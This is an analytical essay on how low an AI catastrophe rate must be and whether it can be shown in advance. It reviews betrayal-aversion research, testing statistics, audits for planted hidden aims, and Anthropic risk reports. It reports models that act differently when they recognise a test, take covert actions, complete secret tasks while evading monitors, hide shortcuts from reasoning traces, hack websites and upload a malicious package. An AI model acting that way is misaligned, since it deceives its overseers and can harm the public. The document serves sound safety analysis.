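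Humanity's total risk is the best baseline for deciding whether to build the AI, because it covers the AI's benefits as well as its failures. But people can easily misuse it. In the fourth row, a defender of the AI could truthfully say that it carries only a tenth of the risk humanity already runs. Kent objected to the asteroid test for a similar reason, and the answer is again to ask whether the total goes up or down. That requires estimating how much AI would reduce other dangers, which is at least as uncertain as the AI's own error rate. The more likely someone thinks humans are to destroy themselves anyway, the more dangerous an AI they can justify with this baseline.

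### Why people demand more of machines

Most people do not apply the substitution argument even to cars. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half imagined a self-driving car, and half imagined a human driver from a ride-sharing company. Only 11% of those who imagined a self-driving car said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than average.

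One reason people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers is that they overrate their own driving. In one survey, the typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly wanted the cars to be safer. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans.

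The researchers then tested whether correcting this belief would make people less demanding. They told half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly consider themselves better than average, which lowered the participants' ratings of their own driving by 12 percentile points. These participants also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%, so most of the demand for above-average safety applied to humans as well. The questions were hypothetical, and people may feel differently after riding in self-driving cars.

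Betrayal may be another reason. In 2003 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler and the marketing researcher Andrew Gershoff published experiments on products that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes one in which people chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious accident, a driver had a 2% chance of dying in the first car and a 1% chance in the second, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the second car's airbag itself. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk of death. When the choice was simply between risks of 2% and 1.01%, people preferred the lower one.

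Koehler and Gershoff found a similar pattern with vaccines. People also awarded more damages to the victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had. The sense of betrayal is stronger when someone has a duty to protect others, so participants considered treason by a military officer a worse betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor.

Other experiments compare being betrayed by a person with losing by chance. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in six countries were less willing to take a risk when another person, rather than chance, would decide the outcome. The average can hide wide variation. Among the 56 students Aimone and colleagues tested, 45% demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery, but 32% did the opposite.

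It is unclear whether people see an AI as a person who can betray them or as an impersonal risk, like a lottery. *Till Tech Do Us Part* reports an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried an identical risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made people less willing to rely on the human advisers, which cut their later earnings by 20%, but it had no such effect with the algorithms. Reluctance to ride in driverless cars may therefore have more to do with losing control, which other research links to distrust of algorithms, than with fear of betrayal.

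### Bias or good reason

Some evidence suggests that these attitudes are biases. *Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five studies in which people chose the safer product more often when something dampened their emotional response, such as seeing a diagram of the risks or choosing for somebody else. People who change their minds after seeing the same numbers in a diagram were probably not relying on a considered objection.

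But Koehler and Gershoff do not think betrayal aversion is always a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had treated it as a useful moral rule that misfires. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), they replied that an airbag that kills a driver does more damage than the death itself, because it can also destroy people's trust in manufacturers and safety agencies. Someone might therefore reasonably give something up to avoid that damage.

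The airbag experiment also differs from many decisions about AI because the driver faces the same harm in both cars, so the lower total risk is clearly better. Suppose a defensive AI would cut the chance of a terrible but survivable pandemic from 2% to 1%, while adding a 0.01% chance that the AI itself takes permanent control. Someone who refused it might think that losing control forever is more than 100 times as bad as the pandemic, so they would not necessarily be making the same mistake as the people who chose the worse airbag.

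Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over algorithms that generally do better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also describe softer forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. A preference for human control over a superhuman AI would currently be of this softer kind, and it is hard to call it a bias when nobody has measured the relevant error rates.

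Even if the average human error rate is measured accurately, an individual can have a good objection to using it as the standard. Suppose a careful driver has half the average risk of a crash, and a driverless car has 90% of it. If everyone switched, crashes would fall by 10%, but the careful driver's own risk would rise by 80%. That driver could consistently support driverless cars for others while refusing to use one. The British draft includes a related principle, that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users. With superhuman AI, individuals could not choose to avoid the risk, because those who declined to use it would still share the risk of extinction.

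Accountability is another reason to treat a machine differently. A reckless driver risks losing their licence, their freedom or their life, which software cannot lose. Governments can hold the company accountable instead. Under the British scheme, a regulated body is responsible for keeping each vehicle safe, and officials can demand data and impose sanctions. This might work better than punishing drivers, because one fine can lead the company to fix every car.

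Some experimental evidence suggests that resentment of betrayal serves a purpose. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) found that groups with betrayal-averse members cooperated more and earned more than groups without them. According to Aimone and colleagues, trust collapsed when an experiment removed the aversion, because more people betrayed their partners, perhaps knowing that betrayal would no longer hurt them. Public anger at a driverless-car crash may likewise push companies to be careful, even if the anger is out of proportion to the harm, but only while people are able to respond. After an irrecoverable catastrophe, no court could fine the company responsible, though the same limit applies to human error, since no court could punish a president who had ended the world by mistake.

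### Whether human reliability carries over to AI

A president who starts a nuclear war will probably lose family, friends and country, and perhaps die. An AI may have nothing comparable to lose. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that humans are reliable because each of them lives at the mercy of the others. Its author admits not knowing why this works, and adds that an alien who understood humans no better than the author does would be foolish to create one.

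The low rate of human-caused catastrophes arguably reflects people's circumstances as well as their characters. People need one another for food, medicine and company. Nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else alone, and even a tyrant depends on soldiers who might refuse an order. Shared biology also makes most people reluctant to kill. If these facts explain why so few people cause catastrophes, the low human rate is weak evidence of how an agent to which they don't apply would behave. The twentieth century offers some support for this argument, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao caused catastrophes after escaping many of the usual restraints.

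Yudkowsky argues that an AI might also keep a clean record only because it is still too weak to overpower people. The LessWrong essay treats a perfect record as necessary but not sufficient, because people have so far observed only a tiny part of what an AI will encounter.

One reply is that AI, unlike the human in the alien thought experiment, does not come from nowhere. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, then on examples of good conduct and people's judgements of their answers. A model may pick up human values from this training, and it certainly learns what people object to. But the writing also includes human vices. One agent in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that its peers were already taking part, an excuse people often give. Copying human behaviour would also not be enough if that behaviour depends on living among equals, because a faithful copy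 of a person might behave as badly as some people do with unlimited power.

A commenter on the essay cited driving as evidence that high reliability is possible. Human drivers crash about once in 100,000 miles and encounter several hazards per mile, so they handle roughly 999,999 of every million hazards without a crash. Self-driving cars are now about as reliable, which suggests that neural networks can reach this level with enough work. But the commenter noted that a driving failure injures or kills a few people, not billions. Another commenter warned that AI is very sensitive to changes in the situations it encounters, so a system that reached even 99.9% reliability would need constant work to stay there.

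Defenders of AI can also point out that developers can test a model far more thoroughly than any government can test an official. They can run it through the same simulated crisis 10,000 times, changing one detail at a time, and read its written reasoning. Nobody could test a president this way, because a president would remember the earlier runs and wouldn't agree to thousands of them. A copy of a model also has the same weights as the one that passed, whereas a person can become less reliable after the test, as the Germanwings co-pilot did when he became ill.

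Testing in simulated crises gives AI an advantage over the human baseline, but the advantage is smaller for detecting hidden aims than for catching ordinary mistakes, because a capable AI may notice that a crisis is simulated.

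## Whether a very low catastrophe rate can be shown in advance

Anyone who sets a limit on the catastrophe rate also needs a way to check, before running a system, whether it meets the limit. In the example of 10,000 copies of an AI doing an official's job, the limit is one catastrophe per ten billion grave decisions. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the copies meet it requires about 30 billion grave decisions without a catastrophe. The copies make ten million grave decisions a year, so reaching that number in real use would take 3,000 years.

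Simulations are quicker. If each simulated decision takes one minute, a million copies of the model could finish 30 billion in three weeks. At one cent each, they would cost $300 million, which a large AI company could afford. But the rule of three also requires independent trials, and nobody could write 30 billion different crises. Testers would probably have an AI generate variations on, say, 10,000 basic scenarios. If the model's success depends almost entirely on the basic scenario, they have effectively run only 10,000 trials, and the most they can show is a failure rate below about one in 3,300.

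Testers also have to notice every failure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The hardest condition to meet is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that a fraction u of real decisions are of kinds the tests leave out, and that the model fails in a fraction q of those. After n trials without a failure, the most that testers can say is that the overall failure rate is below about

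3/n + uq,

and the tests put no limit on q. If one real decision in a million is of an untested kind and the model fails in 1% of those, the second term is one in 100 million. That is 100 times the target, and no number of further trials would reduce it.

### The trustee with a billion dollars

Yudkowsky argues that safe tests of superhuman AI cannot include the situation that matters most. He compares the problem to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. An honest person and a thief waiting for the billion would both return the ten dollars, so the loan gives the lender no more reason to trust the borrower, even if it is repeated 30 billion times.

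He also imagines the philosophers of a Greek city choosing a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching and that adults can punish him, and his mind will be different once he grows up.

Lenders learn something from small loans because careless and impatient thieves don't repay them. Lenders can also increase the loans gradually, which exposes some thieves who would repay ten dollars but keep a million. Tests can similarly weed out many badly aligned AIs. They are least informative about an AI that is patient and clever enough to wait for a better opportunity, which is also the kind most likely to succeed in causing a catastrophe.

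A lender could instead test a borrower with a fake billion. Similarly, AI testers simulate opportunities for sabotage or escape, since nobody could safely give an AI a real chance to disempower humanity. These tests work only if the AI believes the opportunities are real. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the biggest challenge in assessing alignment is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

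To address this, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that might lead it to think it was in a test, and ran most of their important evaluations both with and without suppressing those patterns. They also based scenarios on real work inside the company and filtered out unrealistic messages. Opus 4.6 still reasoned about whether it was in a test roughly as often as its predecessor did, and this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with misuse.

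One of Anthropic's evaluations measures whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but often enough that it would still happen in wide use. Anthropic could not get Opus 4.6 to make a proper attempt at this strategy, and had little confidence in the results.

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic thought the model's actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A model's statements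 about being in a test are therefore poor evidence of how it would behave outside one.

### Planting hidden aims

Researchers can measure how well their methods find hidden aims by deliberately giving models bad aims. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes several such exercises. An automated audit found the problem in seven of ten models instructed to behave in odd and sometimes worrying ways. It also rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than the ordinary versions. In another exercise, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones.

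These are good results, but they come from few cases and from weaker models than Opus 4.6. Even seven successes out of seven in the last two exercises would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 35% of such models. The three saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

A clean audit can lower the chance that a model has a hidden dangerous aim only as far as the audit's miss rate allows. If developers start out 99% sure that a model has no such aim, and an audit would find nine out of ten such aims, a clean result reduces the remaining chance from 1% to about 0.1%. Getting from 1% to one in ten billion would take eight such clean audits if their failures were independent. They probably would not be, because a model able to deceive one audit could likely deceive several.

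### What high-reliability engineers do

Showing by flight tests alone that a new airliner will crash less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flying, so engineers calculate the rate from tests of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and crashes only if all three fail in the same hour. Testing each system for about 3,000 hours could show that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, those 9,000 hours of testing are enough to show that the aircraft's crash rate is below one in a billion per hour. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that all three systems share, the rate could be one in a million. Engineers can make this calculation only when they understand the machine well enough to know how its parts fail.

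Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for use inside the sun's corona. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he writes that such work requires engineers to know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration or sabotage it must withstand. They also need models that predict the device's performance from the properties of its components, including the chance and consequences of each component's failure. They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce many measurements instead of a simple pass or fail, because a small unexpected reading may reveal something the models leave out.

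Full-scale tests come next, and their measurements must also match the predictions. Careful staff check every step of construction, and the organisation investigates near-misses as well as failures. The solar sensor worked on its first flight into the corona, where no one could test it beforehand. This supports Byrnes's view that engineers can succeed on the first attempt, but the sensor's engineers had a detailed theory of the device and could test it against heat and radiation separately.

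Byrnes thinks AI does not yet meet even the first requirement. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do each day, because the business of renting out computing power over the internet did not yet exist. An AI founder would likewise be valuable because it would try things its owners had not thought of.

One reply is that developers need to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. One commenter recommended a method from industrial safety, in which engineers list the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Byrnes answers that nobody understands AI well enough to guarantee that it would obey even "don't break the law". He argues that a smart AI that followed a long list of prohibitions to the letter would find loopholes, while one that reliably followed their spirit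 would need only a single rule against doing bad things. He expects a useful specification to describe the AI's motives rather than its individual actions, but he doesn't know how to write or test one.

Another commenter thought engineers could at least make AI succeed 99.99% of the time at narrow tasks and build from there. Byrnes replied that reliability is different from robustness. A car may work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. He says language models can be very reliable at a particular task in a particular situation, but people can still trick every one of them into breaking its rules. His objection matters less for a narrow job such as checking radar data for false alarms, where tests can closely resemble real use.

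Extreme reliability is unusual even for ordinary software. A commenter who had built dependable computer networks knew how to get from 99% to 99.99% or 99.999%, but had never worked at 99.9999% or above. Another said that after about 99.9%, costs rise much faster than reliability. A system that fails once in ten billion decisions is 99.99999999% reliable.

### Estimating behaviour nobody has observed

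The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate a neural network's failure rate from the way its parts work, as engineers do for hydraulic systems. Its proposal requires a detector, a program that labels an action as catastrophic or harmless. The Center wants to know how likely the model is, given an input from a particular source, to suggest an action that the detector labels catastrophic. The source could be a red team, a group of people who try to make the model misbehave. The team may never find an input that leads to a catastrophic action, but its methods have some chance of producing one, and the Center wants to calculate that chance.

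The detector can be a neural network too, in which case M and C form a single chain of layers, each of which transforms a set of numbers and passes it on. The Center describes all possible inputs with a probability distribution and works out how each layer changes it, rather than running inputs one at a time. The simplest version keeps the distribution normal (a bell curve) throughout. Most layers would distort it into another shape, so after each layer the method replaces the result with the normal distribution that has the same averages and correlations. The estimate is the probability, under the final distribution, that the detector is triggered.

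As a simplified example, suppose that the detector computes a single danger score and flags anything above 6, and that scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten thousand test runs would probably produce no score above 4, but researchers could use the normal curve to estimate that about one score in a billion exceeds 6. Supporting a similar figure by counting failures would take three billion runs. However, the estimate relies on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. If one input in a million switches the model into a hidden mode in which every score exceeds 6, the true rate is 1,000 times the estimate, and 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss it.

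A deceptive model might have a mode of this kind. The Center therefore also proposes breaking each layer's activity into separate features, each with its own probability, so that a rare but dangerous feature could show up in the calculation. Its researchers acknowledge that the standard way of fitting these features rewards accuracy about typical behaviour, while a feature for lethality might matter enormously in rare cases and be almost useless for describing the rest.

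So far the methods have not outperformed importance sampling, an older technique in which researchers search for inputs that make the rare behaviour more likely, test those inputs more often, and then correct the result for the oversampling. The Center also does not yet know how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophes without flagging useful work.

Jones and colleagues found that a model may give a dangerous answer to some queries less than 1% of the time. They also developed a way to forecast the highest probability of unwanted behaviour for any query in a large deployment. They first measure this probability for each query in a small test set. The highest value tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set includes more unusual queries. They fit a curve to the highest values and extend it, much as hydrologists estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of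 records. Their forecasts worked for deployments with up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test.

At that ratio, a test of 30 million queries could forecast the worst of 30 billion. But the method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it would not predict what a model does after recognising an opportunity unlike anything in the test.

### Rates that developers have measured

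The lowest rates that developers have published for deliberate misbehaviour are far above one in ten billion. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding important information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). In tests unlike those used in training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards.

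A rate of 0.4% is one in 250, so developers would need about five more reductions by the same factor to reach one in ten billion. Most covert actions in these tests would not have hurt anyone, so 0.4% is not a catastrophe rate, but it does show how much deliberate misbehaviour can survive training aimed directly at removing it. The true improvement may also be smaller than measured, because the models often remarked that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

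Training can also hide behaviour from the people measuring it. In a hypothetical example, a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its written reasoning. If training penalises it for each shortcut it mentions, it might still take all 40 but mention only 10. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the model was taking two-thirds fewer.

### From "very low" to "low"

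Nobody can yet measure a catastrophe rate for these systems, so developers publish judgements instead. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when the work began, would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low" but not completely negligible. Anthropic has repeated the assessment for newer models.

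| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The case for Opus 4 rested partly on the company's argument that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not consistently hide its reasoning while doing them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the rating but found that some of the supporting conclusions might be overconfident. Its main objection was that a model might do some harmful reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down. The reviewers thought this unlikely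 to create a significant risk in Opus 4, though it slightly reduced their confidence.

By February 2026, Anthropic was relying on similar arguments about a more capable model, Opus 4.6. Researchers told the model to complete a secret task while appearing to do only its assigned one, and it succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored. A plan that needed five such successes in a row would work about once in 5,000 attempts if the successes were independent, but a plan that needed only one would be much more likely to work. Anthropic also argued that earlier models had shown no signs of a consistent hidden aim in wide use and that Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor. It warned that this argument would not cover all future models, and it assumed that Opus 4.6 might still misbehave in rare situations that nobody had tested.

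METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the alignment assessment, and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to inform the decision to release it. Gathering the same evidence about a system that could disempower humanity would mean exposing people to that risk first.

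Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from AI automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR (2026) then published an updated review covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

In April, while assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Experience with earlier models was also weaker evidence of safety by then. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Mythos was a larger advance over Opus 4.6 than Model 2 was over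 the models before it.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised the misalignment rating to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and Mowshowitz writes that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

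Ord and colleagues proposed a formula for estimating risk when a safety argument may be flawed, which shows how this can make sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is one in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. If incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the overall risk doubles to about one in 1,000, even though the risk if the argument is sound is still one in 100,000.

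The claim that most needs this correction is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act in ways that evade monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it. But much of the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them, so more evaluations of the same kind would not remove the doubt.

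### Words without numbers

Anthropic does not commit to any maximum risk by using the terms "very low" and "low". Bowman and colleagues say they called their document a risk report rather than a safety case to make clear that they were not claiming to have met a predetermined level of risk. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 1% and another who takes it to mean one in a million could both accept the report. If these figures were yearly chances of extinction, 1% would be a million times Russell's less strict limit, and one in a million would be 100 times that limit.

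The ratings also don't specify whether the risk is per model, per year or for the whole transition to superhuman AI, and these would require very different precautions. Even if the ratings were percentages, they would not be catastrophe rates, because the companies' reviewers are judging whether a model might contribute to a later catastrophe, which could also depend on what people and other AIs do. The labels "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse too. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card's summary, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the body said "very low".

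Anthropic describes the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than before, and reviewers can still check that against the evidence. The reports also contain specific claims that could turn out to be false, such as how often a model completes a secret task. Anthropic wrote in April that its standards would be insufficient for more capable models, so it cannot easily defend applying the same standards to a stronger model.

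If a company put the risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000 per model, it would have to explain any increase. A regulator could also add up the risk from ten models, compare the company's figure with another company's, and refuse a licence above a set limit. But readers could mistake a precise number for a measurement when it was only a guess. A range with a stated unit would reduce this problem, especially if the company said in advance what evidence would change the range and what it would do if the range rose too high.

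Outsiders would still need to check the judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review, and a trust that helps govern the company can request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report. He also expects that if a model crossed a company's risk threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way around it. A numerical limit would make such a change easier to see but would not prevent it.
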